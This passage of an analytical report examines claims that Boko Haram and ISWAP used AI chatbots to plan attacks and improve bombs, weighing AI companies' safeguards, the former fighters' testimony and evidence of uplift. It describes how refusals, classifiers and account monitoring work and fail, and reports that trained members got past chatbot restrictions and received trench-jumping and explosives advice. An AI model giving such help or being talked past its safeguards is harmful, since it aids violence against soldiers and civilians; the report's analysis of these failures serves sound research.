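Byman hasn't necessarily changed his mind. The July brief accepted that small improvements matter where "a capable group is already carrying out large numbers of attacks", and few groups fit that description better than ISWAP.

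## The AI companies' case for their safeguards

AI companies have mostly stayed out of the argument about how much chatbots help terrorists. In response to the Boko Haram study, they say they forbid terrorist use, block dangerous requests in several ways and have better safeguards now than in 2024. This defense is more convincing for some requests than for others, because a company can be very strict about viruses but have few safeguards against a question about a jammed rifle.

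### From the usage policy to the police

Every company starts with a usage policy, the rules that customers accept when they open an account. Nathan Heath reports in *Closing the Gap* (2026) that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all prohibit using their tools for terrorism, though only in brief statements. Heath runs an AI safety start-up and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant. A policy gives the company grounds to close an account and guides the people who decide what the model should refuse, but it can't stop anyone from typing a question.

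Those people then train the model to refuse. A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will comply with almost any request. Developers then train it further on examples, rewarding refusals of dangerous requests and useful answers to harmless ones. This produces a strong tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but it is less reliable than a fixed rule. The model also has only the conversation to go on, which normally doesn't show whether a question about a worn gun part comes from an ISWAP armourer or a hunter. According to the Al Jazeera story in Dominican Republic Post, Boko Haram's foreign trainers taught its members how to get round safeguards as well as how to ask questions.

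Companies can add classifiers, which are separate programs that score text for danger. One classifier can check what the user typed before the chatbot answers, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. A company can improve a classifier without retraining the chatbot, so it can respond quickly to a new kind of misuse.

Because dangerous requests are very rare, most of the messages a classifier flags can be harmless. In a hypothetical example, a company handles a billion messages a day, and one in a million comes from someone planning an attack. Its classifier catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. It would catch 990 of the 1,000 dangerous messages but also flag about a million harmless ones, so only about one flagged message in a thousand would be dangerous. The company could make the classifier less sensitive and miss more attackers,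 or leave it alone and annoy a million customers a day. The choice is much easier on subjects that few honest customers ask about.

Monitoring an account over weeks can reveal misuse that is hard to see in single messages. Questions about trenches, night driving and how soldiers rotate guard duty are each fairly ordinary, but together they look like preparation for a raid. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts and block related ones when it detects misuse. Bans work less well against an organisation that can move to another account or platform. Each company also saw only the questions sent to its own chatbot, so if a raid was planned with three chatbots, all three companies might have missed it.

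Anthropic says it also has dedicated threat intelligence teams. Their investigators need a lead to start from, such as a flagged conversation, a tip or a name on a jihadist forum. They can act on questions that no filter should block. If they know that an account belongs to ISWAP, they can close it even if the user has only asked about motorcycles. But the privacy software on Boko Haram's laptops would have made leads harder to find.

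Companies can also refer a case to the police, as OpenAI says it does. This works best against a plotter at a known address in a country with a functioning police force. A company that identified an AI unit on an island in Lake Chad could tell the American or Nigerian authorities, but police could not quickly reach the unit. An army or intelligence service might still be able to use the information.

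Stacking safeguards helps most when they fail on different requests. If a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in ten, and a classifier misses one in ten of those, only one in a hundred gets through. But when a dangerous request looks harmless, the model and the classifier will probably fail together, because both work from the same text. A third text filter wouldn't add much. Knowing who the customer is would help a lot more, but companies often know very little about their customers.

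### Why viruses get stricter filters than bombs

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that flag messages on most chemistry, biology and cybersecurity topics, as Uri Klempner describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (2026). The filters must inconvenience many chemistry students, which Anthropic evidently accepted. No company could filter vehicle repair, translation or map reading this broadly and still have a viable product.

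The companies' priorities are clearest in the documents that set out how they will manage the worst dangers from their models: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Heath compared all three and found that none treats terrorism as a separate risk area, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as people who might seek weapons of mass destruction. The companies concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts against its developers' wishes.

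Heath describes the companies as focusing on CBRN weapons and "high-yield explosives." A truck bomb big enough to bring down a building presumably counts as high-yield. The roadside bombs that kill a few people at a time in Borno may not, in which case they would fall under the general rules against terrorism and violence. The companies give even less attention to rifles, ambushes and fuel supplies.

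System cards, the reports that companies publish with a new model to describe how they tested it, contain a little more about terrorism. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the kinds of forbidden content that the company tests for. Anthropic's testers used extremism as a scenario for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company defines the word in these cards, and Heath found no similar language in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three companies have released newer models since. A test for extremism may also fail to show whether a model would help someone fight, because a model could pass by refusing to write a jihadist sermon and still explain how to service a captured machine gun.

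There is a decent argument for putting CBRN weapons first. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a million people works out to an average of a thousand deaths a year. Strict filters on virology also hinder relatively few customers. An article in TIME suggests that both genuine concern and the risk of legal liability motivate the companies' work to guard against such weapons, and cites the safety commitments they made at an international summit in Seoul.

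Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks the companies pay too much attention to how large a disaster could be and too little to how likely it is. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Brobst points out that terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives, while nobody has yet carried out a nuclear or radiological terrorist attack. AI companies have spent the past year hiring CBRN specialists, and they give grants to organisations that work on CBRN threats, but Brobst sees relatively little comparable work on conventional weapons.

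Brobst is probably right about the imbalance, but correcting it wouldn't make filtering easy. In one of Brobst's scenarios, militants in Africa capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, and use AI to translate the manual into Bambara, a West African language. The request doesn't mention killing anyone. A filter could block all translation of weapons manuals, but this would also affect soldiers, collectors and historians. A company might well accept that, since those customers are few. It could hardly block questions about engines or food supplies, which an army also needs answered.

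### What the companies said about Boko Haram

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its policies prohibit terrorist and violent extremist activity, and that it designs its models to refuse requests about building weapons or facilitating violence. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that the company's safeguards "are built to refuse dangerous requests", including requests about attack planning and explosives. In these statements, neither company disputed the former members' accounts or said how often its safeguards worked.

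Google disputed the study. Karl Ryan, a Google spokesman, said the company's technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse", according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. This is hard to assess because Juelich collected people's memories of what chatbots had told them, so Google's experts may have judged those descriptions without seeing any of Gemini's actual answers. Google would probably have mentioned it if they had found the original conversations in its records. Even if Google is right about Gemini, its finding doesn't cover the other five chatbots.

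The Washington Examiner's article includes no reply from Meta, xAI or DeepSeek, and it isn't clear whether any of them has commented elsewhere.

None of the quoted replies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mentions finding or banning an account linked to Boko Haram. Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google before she published, so those two had some time to look. A failed search wouldn't prove much, because most of the activity was about two years old or older by then and the companies may no longer have had the records. The former members' remarks about blocked accounts suggest that some safeguard may have worked at the time, without anyone at the company realising that the users were linked to Boko Haram. Or the company may have blocked them for an unrelated reason, such as a payment problem.

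The companies' case is stronger when they discuss the requests themselves. They told The New York Times that some of the information is "dual use", meaning that it also has legitimate purposes. That argument applies to the motorcycle question but not to the ones about explosives, where the companies' own rules support Juelich's position.

Another common defence is that the information is already public. Brobst replies that people are more likely to use information that is easier to get, and compares two attacks in the United States. The Oklahoma City bombers, who killed 168 people in 1995, drew on military training, weapons manuals and a novel. The Boston Marathon bombers of 2013 followed instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine and made much smaller, cruder devices. Brobst attributes the difference to better information, but military training also gives people practice, so the comparison is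 weaker evidence about chatbots than Brobst thinks. Still, the defence is weaker for a chatbot than for a library, because a chatbot can pick out the relevant page, translate it and answer follow-up questions.

The companies also say that their newer models, though more powerful, have stronger safety measures than the ones the former members used. The New York Times contrasts this with a July report in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI firms, concluded that safety commitments had mostly eroded across the industry in a year. Both could be true, because a company can weaken its promises while improving its filters. A bigger problem for the companies is that the filters may have improved unevenly. If those for biology, chemistry and hacking improved most, someone asking about an ambush in 2026 may face much the same safeguards as in 2024. Tests of recent models,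 such as the GAO's, are better evidence than the companies' assurances.

### Only as strong as the weakest

Anthropic's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that "no single company can counter these threats alone." Juelich went further, telling the paper that "we are only as strong as the weakest one," so one provider's strong safeguards don't make society safer if other companies don't care about safety.

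Her argument depends on users being willing to switch, and Boko Haram's members were. Juelich found that they used the different chatbots interchangeably. Suppose that five chatbots each refuse a dangerous request 99 percent of the time, and that a sixth refuses it half the time. Someone who tries each of them once has about a 52 percent chance of getting an answer. If the five careful companies made their refusals perfect, the chance would fall only to 50 percent. If the sixth company matched the others at 99 percent, it would fall to about 6 percent. (This assumes that the chatbots fail independently. Real ones probably fail on many of the same requests, but the careless company would still matter most.)

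More than one provider seems to have weak safeguards. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI and DeepSeek failing grades, and most of the other firms got middling ones. In October, three in five models failed a terrorism safety test by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

Juelich's slogan is slightly overstated, because it implies that all answers are equally good. A group that loses access to the best chatbot may have to use one that makes more mistakes, and a mistake with explosives can kill the person who asked. So a careful company still achieves something by refusing, even if a careless competitor answers.

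How much the safeguards achieve depends on the task. Klempner, who works for a company that tests AI safety, argues that protecting the leading hosted models is worthwhile even though open-weight models exist. These models are less capable, and the gap is widest on the hardest technical problems. This is reassuring about engineered viruses but much less so about captured rifles, which an older free model can probably explain well enough. Klempner also argues that many would-be attackers give up when a plot takes more effort, and that switching to an open-weight model takes effort. This is plausible for someone working alone, but less so for Boko Haram's AI units, which have engineers who can make the switch.

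Cooperation between companies is also better suited to stopping propaganda than the misuse of chatbots. Heath notes that nearly all the AI labs or their parent companies have joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that shares a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist content. These fingerprints can help many sites remove copies of the same execution video, but they can't identify a question that nobody has asked a chatbot before. Hersman, who praised the companies' work on "really firm guardrails", told the Washington Examiner that the work is harder when they do it "generically". Companies could look for more specific patterns if they knew what particular groups were trying to do, which is one reason she wants them to exchange information with governments.

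The weakest-provider problem also gives companies a reason to do less. A company that tightens its filters may lose honest customers to a laxer rival, and terrorists can switch to that rival too. A rule for the whole industry would remove that excuse, but it would have to cover more than one country. If American companies alone tightened their filters, Boko Haram's members could put the same questions to DeepSeek, which they already know how to use. The United States and China could take this up in their planned talks on AI safety, and Chow reports calls for them to do so.

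## Can the former fighters' accounts be trusted?

Nearly everything outsiders know about Boko Haram's use of chatbots comes from 27 former members. Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with them in northeast Nigeria. They came from both factions, and according to ADF Magazine they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. In *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, a story in the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, Mohammed (2026) describes the study as based "primarily" on these interviews. The study has no chat logs, seized laptops or company account records to check them against.

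A sample of 27 is respectable for this kind of work. A 2022 study of former members by RESOLVE Network, a research group on violent extremism, used 13 interviews. *Is Education Haram?*, by Bukar, Hoechner and colleagues, drew on 18 interviews and group conversations. But another team interviewed 119 former members in Borno and neighbouring Adamawa, according to IBTimes UK's *Boko Haram terrorists 'recruited by friends and family', not imams*.

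For a study of AI, though, who the witnesses were matters more than how many there were. Ordinary fighters weren't allowed to use the chatbots, so 100 of them might have known less about them than five commanders did. The sample still can't show how common chatbot use was. One former JAS commander described a single AI unit of 23 people, almost as many as Juelich interviewed from the whole movement.

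Juelich told France 24 that it is generally hard to get people to talk about this, and that even after almost a decade of work on Boko Haram she needed to build a lot of trust. Repeat interviews also help, because a researcher can go back to a surprising answer and see whether the story changes. But people who get to know an interviewer also learn what interests her, and may shape their answers to fit.

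### When the interviews took place

News reports give different dates for Juelich's interviews, mainly because some confuse when she spoke to people with the years those people described. Her Lawfare article dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. The Washington Examiner agrees, and so does Chow, who wrote in July 2026 that they had taken place over the past year. France 24 puts the most recent ones in mid-2025, and Small Wars Journal puts most of them in 2023 and 2024.

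Juelich's own dates for her interviews are the ones to use. They are easy to confuse with the period she says the interviews "cover", as she did on the podcast with Byman and colleagues. That period is 2023, 2024 and the first part of 2025, and it refers to when the events people described took place. Only one former member could speak about 2025, according to the AFP story in eNCA.

A commander who described a workshop held in 2023 was recalling an event from roughly two or three years earlier. People usually remember that such an event happened, and who was there, better than its date or the exact words on a screen. The delay therefore weakens claims about what a chatbot answered more than the claim that the training took place.

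The list of chatbots is a small test of the witnesses' memory. Former members named DeepSeek among the tools they had used, but it was little known outside China until January 2025, when its app became popular worldwide. Perhaps the one witness who knew about 2025 mentioned it, or the foreign trainers followed the industry closely. Some witnesses may also have included names they learned only after leaving. That would be a reason not to rely on their accounts for which model did what, but it wouldn't discredit them.

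### Reasons to believe them

Members of two factions that fight each other gave similar accounts, which is the best evidence in the study's favour. Both described specialised units, restricted access and training by outsiders, but HSToday reports that they named different jihadist contacts as their teachers. People repeating a shared story would probably have named the same ones. They also couldn't have copied their accounts from coverage of the study, because Juelich finished her interviews months before she published.

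Agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence if the former fighters had talked to each other. Nigeria's main exit programme, Operation Safe Corridor, takes in former members of both factions, so former rivals can meet there and compare memories. Agreement on the broad outline also doesn't verify a detail that only one person mentioned, such as the size of a unit.

Many of the details are also unflattering, which makes them more believable. A former fighter told Juelich that the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60 of them. Others said the chatbots gave wrong answers, and that they still had to "supplement with our brain". A former ISWAP member said the idea of jumping trenches on motorcycles came from a film, and that the riders needed repeated practice after consulting the AI. A former ISWAP commander called Munzir said how many died and how many succeeded in the motorcycle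 training, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Someone inventing a story about the power of AI would have little reason to credit a film and practice, or to mention the deaths.

Some former members also told Juelich that they were open to using mass-casualty weapons. A person who wants to convince the authorities that they have reformed would hardly volunteer this. (A person who wants to sound important might.)

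Support from other researchers is weaker than it looks. Graig Klein, a specialist at Leiden, said the interviews supported Klein's own research. Klein was working on the subject before the interviews began and had co-written a concept note, *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024). In *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Leiden University's summary of Klein's France 24 interview, Klein describes AI as a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do.

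Klein's specialist judgement that Juelich's account fits a wider pattern makes the account more plausible. But Klein doesn't claim to have found another witness to the training in Borno or to have seen the units' conversations with chatbots. Terrorist groups in general could be using AI this way even if Juelich's witnesses were wrong about how Boko Haram organised it.

The closest thing to separate evidence about the group itself is an April 2025 article, from which GNET took its example of ISWAP's AI editing. The article came out before Juelich started her interviews, so it can't be based on her work. It supports the claim that ISWAP had AI tools by then, but not that anyone used them to plan a raid.

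### Reasons to be careful

Former fighters may have reasons to exaggerate. They may hope a foreign researcher can help them, or enjoy having inside knowledge of something outsiders find alarming. Blaming foreign trainers and AI could also make their own part in the violence seem smaller. Part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied on defectors' false claims about weapons, which officials who already feared those weapons were too ready to believe. Juelich's witnesses were not promoting a comparable war, and she says their account surprised her, so she probably wasn't looking for it. But researchers and journalists who worry about AI should still be wary of testimony that matches their fears.

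Honest witnesses can also be wrong about things they didn't see. Because of the access rules, many members could only pass questions to a commander or an AI unit. They had to take somebody's word that the reply came from a chatbot and not from an experienced bomb-maker or a contact in Islamic State. One former commander told Juelich that "boys that have received extensive training" got past the chatbots' restrictions. The commander was describing other people's work, but may well have watched them do it. The technical specialists are better witnesses to the exchanges with the chatbots, and commanders to how the leadership organised the work.

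Researchers also can't interview fighters who have died, and they rarely get to talk to committed members who are still fighting. According to RESOLVE Network, Operation Safe Corridor accepts people whom military intelligence considers "low risk". Someone who ran an AI unit might not qualify, or might hide that work to qualify. If Juelich found many of her witnesses through official channels, she could have missed the people who knew most, and her account might even understate what the units did.

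People who leave may also think differently from those who stay. Most of the former members interviewed for The Conversation's *Boko Haram and western education* had no objection to Western education, and many had enrolled themselves or their children in Western schools. They may have been more likely to leave because they held those views, adopted them after leaving, or said what they thought a university researcher wanted to hear. The same could apply to enthusiasm for AI. If members who liked new technology were more likely to leave, Juelich's interviews would make the movement seem more interested in chatbots than it is.

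The finding on education does help with a different doubt, whether a movement known for rejecting Western learning would use American chatbots. Apparently many of its members never took the slogan that literally. Juelich said on the podcast that the groups mostly typed their questions in English and Arabic, which requires some schooling. The specialists who staffed the units were probably more likely than most members to have it.

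### How would a camp get online?

Internet access around Lake Chad is poor, and the factions' strongholds are on islands, in forests and in hills. Readers could reasonably wonder how AI units there connected to services based in California.

The trainers' equipment only partly resolves this. Chow reports that their laptops came with VPNs (virtual private networks), which send a user's traffic through another computer so that websites can't easily tell where the user is. A VPN would help fighters in Borno hide their location from OpenAI, but it only works if the laptop is already online. ADF Magazine says the trainers also supplied "encrypted internet connections", which might mean satellite equipment or just the VPNs.

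The movement's other online activity is better evidence. It was already in contact with Islamic State online in 2014. In April 2025 Bulama Bukarti, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, said that Boko Haram members were openly running TikTok accounts and hosting live sessions in Hausa, according to Afripost's *Boko Haram uses TikTok, deploys drones for surveillance* (2025). Live video needs a far better connection than a chatbot does. A minute of it can use several thousand kilobytes, while a typed question and a long answer use perhaps ten once the page has loaded. The hosts may have been in a town with good reception, but a member of an AI unit could also go to one.

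Juelich said on the podcast that, according to her witnesses, fighters used to contact Islamic State operatives when they captured an unfamiliar weapon. The operatives helped them online or sent someone in person. So the factions could already send technical questions out of the bush and get answers before they had chatbots. Replacing the person who answered with a chatbot is a much smaller change than connecting an isolated camp for the first time.

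The factions didn't need coverage everywhere. Leaders restricted phones and internet access because they didn't trust their foot soldiers, so one satellite dish or one spot with a mobile signal could serve a whole unit. Poor coverage is therefore a weak objection to the claim that members consulted AI before and after attacks, but a much stronger objection to the claim that they consulted it during attacks.

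Reports of new weapons give another partial check. Former ISWAP members said AI helped the group arm its drones, and ISWAP did send four drones carrying grenades against a military base in Borno. Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* dates the attack to April 2025 and calls it the group's first direct attack with drones. The attack confirms that ISWAP was working on armed drones, but it doesn't show who or what helped. If it was the first, most of the witnesses had left before the group succeeded. They could have seen the experiments but may have heard about the success from someone else.

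### What would settle the matter

A captured laptop from an AI unit would be stronger evidence than another dozen interviews. Saved conversations would show what the members asked, in which language, how the chatbot replied and how often it refused. If the conversations had been deleted, the browser history would still show which services the members visited and when. One laptop couldn't show how common the practice was, but several from different camps and both factions would come close to proving Juelich's main claim. Finding no trace of any chatbot on a group of captured computers that clearly belonged to bomb-makers would count against the claim, especially if the computers dated from 2024.

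Company records could confirm the former fighters' testimony but could not easily refute it, because a failed search might only mean that VPNs had hidden the users. A company would have strong evidence if it found a set of paid accounts that shared payment details, were used to ask about Nigerian army positions and moved together whenever one was blocked. Former members could make the search much easier by supplying an email address, a payment name or the approximate date of a ban.

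Intelligence agencies may already have some of the answers. On the podcast, Juelich asked them to assess how terrorist groups use AI and to trace who is training which groups. Travel records or intercepted messages could identify the foreign trainers. An agency could probably confirm their visits without revealing how it knew, but outsiders would then have to trust the agency as well as the witnesses.

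Other researchers could test Juelich's account with a second field study. Ideally, a different team would find its own witnesses, perhaps among people who left the movement in Chad, Niger or Cameroon and are less likely to know hers. Interviewers should first ask how the group learned to repair a captured gun or why it changed the way it attacked, without mentioning AI until the witness does. If former commanders and technicians repeatedly brought up chatbots and AI units unprompted, the outline of Juelich's account would be hard to doubt. If people who held the same jobs in the same years had never heard of the units, she probably found a few unusual camps rather than a practice widespread in both factions.

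## Did AI make the group more dangerous?

In his editor's note to the Lawfare article, Byman says AI has made Boko Haram "more deadly", but Juelich doesn't go that far in her study. According to HSToday, she neither measures how much AI improved the movement's capabilities nor claims that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. She reports that former members repeatedly described practical gains, mainly bigger explosions and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units.

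Measuring the uplift would require comparing Boko Haram with a hypothetical version of the group that had the same foreign trainers, internet access and experienced fighters, but no chatbots. If ChatGPT gives a commander a useful answer that a nearby bomb-maker would have given him the same afternoon, the uplift is zero, but if he would otherwise have needed six months to find it, the uplift is six months. Uplift can also be negative, when a chatbot's advice is worse than what the fighters would have done without it.

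A comparison of Boko Haram before and after 2023 wouldn't give the same result, because a lot besides chatbots changed in those years.

ASIS quotes a passage from the study that seems to make a stronger claim, that gains in areas such as recruitment and intelligence gathering reinforce each other and make possible "complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks", that no single gain would have allowed. But the example in the passage involves airport security, which doesn't come up in the published accounts from Borno, so it is probably a general illustration. An attack that depends on several improvements also doesn't necessarily need AI for any of them.

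Former members gave three accounts with enough detail to ask what the chatbot contributed.

### Motorcycles over the trenches

The Nigerian army digs trenches around its bases. When ISWAP fighters attacked on motorcycles, they got stuck in the trenches and soldiers shot them. The group got the idea of jumping across from a film. "We used AI to learn how to do this," a former member said in an AFP story carried by eNCA.

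Linus Aleke quotes more of this account in *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, a report for the Nigerian broadcaster Arise. The fighters told the chatbot which motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and it gave them steps to follow. Mechanics then modified the motorcycles. Dexter Ingram adds in *The Handler Was the App* that the riders dug practice trenches, filled them with broken glass and fire, and kept jumping until they stopped falling in. According to The Decoder, eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

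Ingram, who used to lead the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, writes that the riders then "took the base". The former member AFP quotes said only that "the next time we attacked, we could jump". This is a smaller claim, because riders who get across a trench still have to fight the soldiers behind it.

The chatbot provided instructions fitted to particular motorcycles and a particular gap. That is more than a film can provide, and probably more convenient than searching through videos of stunt riders. But the idea, the mechanical work and the riding skill came from elsewhere. Without a chatbot, the same mechanics and riders might have managed the jump anyway after more experiments, or given up after the first few deaths.

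The deaths also make it hard to say that the AI replaced trial and error. If the two figures cover everyone who tried, about 70 percent of the riders died. The instructions may have been poor, or they may have been good and the practice trenches lethal anyway. On these numbers, the project seems to have hurt ISWAP more than it helped, though less so if the eight survivors could teach others, since the group would then avoid repeating most of the losses.

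### Twenty fighters instead of 200

The second account concerns the attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. The former fighter said AI helped them learn that it "sometimes makes sense to only send 20". He also said they learned more about coordinating attacks and using smaller units.

Using smaller attacks could be a substantial improvement for the group. Vision of Humanity, the website of a think tank that compiles global indices of peace and terrorism, suggests that a smaller force with AI advice may be harder to wear down than a larger, less disciplined one. But a force of 200 that loses 60 fighters has lost 30 percent. If a force of 20 also loses 30 percent, it loses six, and ten such attacks would lose the same 60. The group gains only if the smaller units lose a lower share of their fighters, or if 20 fighters can achieve much more than a tenth of what 200 did. The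 former fighter's account doesn't include results for the smaller attacks.

The advice wasn't new. Armies have taught small-unit tactics for generations, and Islamic State's advisers were teaching Boko Haram military tactics in 2014. Losing 60 people also gave the group a strong reason to change tactics, even without AI. AI may have helped most by explaining the failure in terms that commanders would accept, or by giving a junior planner support for arguing against a commander who liked large attacks. If so, AI did make the group more capable, but its effect would be very hard to separate from what the group learned from the defeat.

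The movement also still mounts large attacks. In October 2026 ISWAP fighters attacked a special forces battalion in Kukawa, in Borno, from four directions. The army said it killed more than 25 of them and recovered 14 bodies, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). ISWAP also attacked a brigade headquarters at Buni Gari, in Yobe, at night, and the army said it killed at least 50 fighters, according to News Central's *Nigeria Troops Kill 50 ISWAP Fighters in Buni Gari*. Armies tend to overstate enemy losses, but even 14 dead would be most of a 20-strong unit.

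These attacks don't contradict the former fighter, who said "sometimes". Several small units attacking from different sides would also look like one large force to the soldiers inside. But the attacks show that the group has still suffered heavy losses despite the lesson, wherever it came from.

### Bigger explosions

A former JAS commander told Juelich that the group's bombs used to make smaller explosions and that advice from AI made them "heavier". According to eNCA, the group also learned of new types of explosive device from chatbots. ASIS reports that the group used AI to build bombs that caused fewer casualties in its own ranks.

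This is the strongest case for uplift of the three accounts. A bigger explosion is a definite physical change, and the commander credited AI with the specific advice that produced it. People can't safely work this out by experiment, whereas fighters can survive some failed raids and learn from them.

But the commander also said that "they studied it", so the group's own bomb-makers did some of the work. They had plenty of experience. The Whistler's *Trap After Battle* reports that the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project documented over 1,200 incidents involving improvised bombs in the Lake Chad area between 2020 and 2023, a period mostly before the first AI training. Islamic State also had its own bomb-makers, and the foreign trainers might have passed on the same improvement in person. Nobody outside the group has compared the bombs from before and after, so the only evidence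 for "heavier" is one man's description.

A bigger explosion doesn't always kill more people. Analysts quoted by The Whistler, a Nigerian news site, say the change in ISWAP's roadside bombing is in how the group places its bombs. It used to plant them wherever it had an opportunity, but now it studies the army's habits and targets commanders. That requires people to watch the roads. A chatbot might help organise what they see, but the analysts don't mention AI.

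### What else made ISWAP stronger

The movement has become more active. Vision of Humanity counts 20 ISWAP attacks in 2024 and 92 in 2025. The 2025 attacks killed 384 people. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (2025), a report by the African research organisation Good Governance Africa, counts over 300 incidents across the northeast and the Lake Chad area by July 2025. It also reports that ISWAP overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of that year. The totals differ partly because the second count isn't limited to ISWAP.

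The timing of the AI training doesn't fit this rise very well. The first lessons took place around 2023, but Vision of Humanity counted only 20 ISWAP attacks in 2024, the year that much of the testimony concerns. The units may have needed a year or two to become useful, or AI may have had little to do with the later surge. The former members can't settle this, because nearly all of them left before the surge began.

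The longer history also weakens the case that AI made the group more dangerous, because Boko Haram was at its deadliest years before AI chatbots were available. Jihadist violence in Nigeria has risen for two years but peaked about a decade ago, according to *Mine kills eight Nigerian troops* (2026), an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News.

Good Governance Africa attributes the resurgence partly to better logistics, and points to foreign fighters, drones and coordinated offensives. Foreign trainers make the effect of AI especially hard to isolate, because the people who taught ISWAP to use chatbots may also have given it combat advice on the same visit, and either could explain better raids afterwards.

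Foreigners may explain little of the group's modernisation, though. The Institute for Security Studies, which interviewed former fighters at a centre in Cameroon between 2020 and 2026, describes Islamic State's involvement in ISWAP's activities as limited. That is compatible with occasional training visits, but fits less well with Islamic State directing the modernisation. It is also a reason to look for local causes.

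Armed drones are one of the clearest changes. ISWAP first used them in combat on 24 December 2024, when four drones carrying grenades attacked a base at Wajiroko, in Borno, and injured at least five soldiers, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Lake Chad Basin insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones*. Two more drone attacks followed, in Damaturu and Abadam. (Acts Social gives April 2025 for what appears to be the same first attack. The December date fits the former members' accounts better, because it falls within the period that most of them describe.)

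Former members called AI crucial to the drone project, so drones and AI aren't wholly separate explanations for any increased danger from the group. But ISWAP would quite likely have carried out drone attacks without AI. Vision of Humanity reports that 565 armed groups, including national militaries, carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025, and probably only a small fraction of them needed a chatbot. AI may only have let ISWAP start sooner. The first attack injured soldiers but, as far as the report shows, killed none.

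Captured weapons also strengthen the group, and each base it overruns can supply weapons for the next attack. AI may add to this effect if a chatbot explains how to operate a captured gun that the fighters couldn't otherwise use. They would need both the gun and the explanation, so there is no right way to divide the result between the two.

The movement also has informants, and the title of the earlier Institute for Security Studies analysis credits them with the resurgence. Informants can report when a base is short of soldiers, which is likely to matter more than general advice about how to attack bases. No commercial chatbot has that information unless a user enters it.

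The army's weaknesses made all of this easier. Good Governance Africa's report covers both ISWAP's revival and the limits of Nigeria's military response. Vision of Humanity adds that poverty, missing public services and abuses by the security forces keep supplying recruits. A group with more recruits attacking a poorly defended base may win without any new ideas.

None of these explanations rules out a contribution from AI. But they are enough to account for a resurgence without it, so the resurgence isn't good evidence that AI made the group more dangerous.

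### Small gains and wrong answers

Small gains from AI could still lead to many deaths because ISWAP attacks so often. Suppose, for illustration, that AI made every ISWAP attack in 2025 deadlier by 5 percent, the low end of Bacon's guesses. About 18 of the 384 people killed would have lived without AI. The figure rises to about 35 at 10 percent and 64 at 20 percent, the high end. A 5 percent increase would make little difference for a lone attacker who strikes once.

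This calculation also shows why the argument is so hard to settle with the available data. The number of attacks more than quadrupled in a year, and a 5 percent effect wouldn't be visible in a change that large, even though 18 deaths are not trivial. So the lack of a visible AI effect in the attack figures doesn't show that there wasn't one.

The calculation covers only deaths per attack. If AI also lets the group repair more weapons or lose fewer fighters, the group can attack more often, and the increase in attacks multiplies any increase in deaths per attack.

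However, a group that asks a chatbot for advice every day will also receive more wrong answers than one that asks once a year. A wrong answer about explosives can kill the person who follows it, which may explain some of the deaths in experiments that former members described to Juelich.

Such a death may deprive the group of a bomb-maker with ten years' experience, who is much harder to replace than an ordinary fighter. Any estimate of how much AI helped the group has to subtract these losses. Interviews will tend to understate them, because the people who trusted the worst answers are the least likely to have survived.

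Ingram, drawing on the CSIS brief, notes that amateurs constantly fail at violence for reasons a chatbot can't fix, such as stress, lack of money and having nobody to trust. Boko Haram has fewer of these problems, so modest help could be more useful to it than to a beginner. But because the group is experienced, it already knew much of what a chatbot could tell it.

AI probably made the group somewhat more dangerous, and the explosives account is the best reason to think so. The evidence doesn't show how much more dangerous, and it gives no reason to rank AI above captured weapons or the army's weakness as a cause of ISWAP's revival.

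### What would a measurement need?

To test whether AI made the group more dangerous, researchers could compare attacks planned with a chatbot's help with other attacks from the same months, looking at deaths on both sides and whether the attackers took the base. They would need to know when each camp got its laptops, when its commanders took the training and which attacks they planned with a chatbot.

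ISWAP's structure might help researchers isolate AI's effect. According to the Institute for Security Studies, its territory is fragmented and its zone commanders have considerable operational autonomy. If one zone got AI in early 2023 and a similar zone got it a year later, researchers could check whether the first zone's results improved sooner. Comparing them would remove the effect of anything that hit both zones equally, such as a shortage of soldiers across Borno.

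It wouldn't remove every problem. Leaders chose which commanders attended the training and presumably chose good ones, whose attacks might have improved anyway. If trainers taught tactics along with chatbots, the effects of the two would still be hard to separate. The casualty figures are also rough. At Kukawa, for example, the army claimed at least 25 deaths but had recovered 14 bodies.

The alternative is a controlled trial, in which researchers give a chatbot to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who don't have one. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines problems with the methods of these "human uplift studies". Nobody can ethically run one on bomb-making or raids, so researchers would have to choose a harmless task that needs similar skills, such as getting an unfamiliar pump or engine to work.

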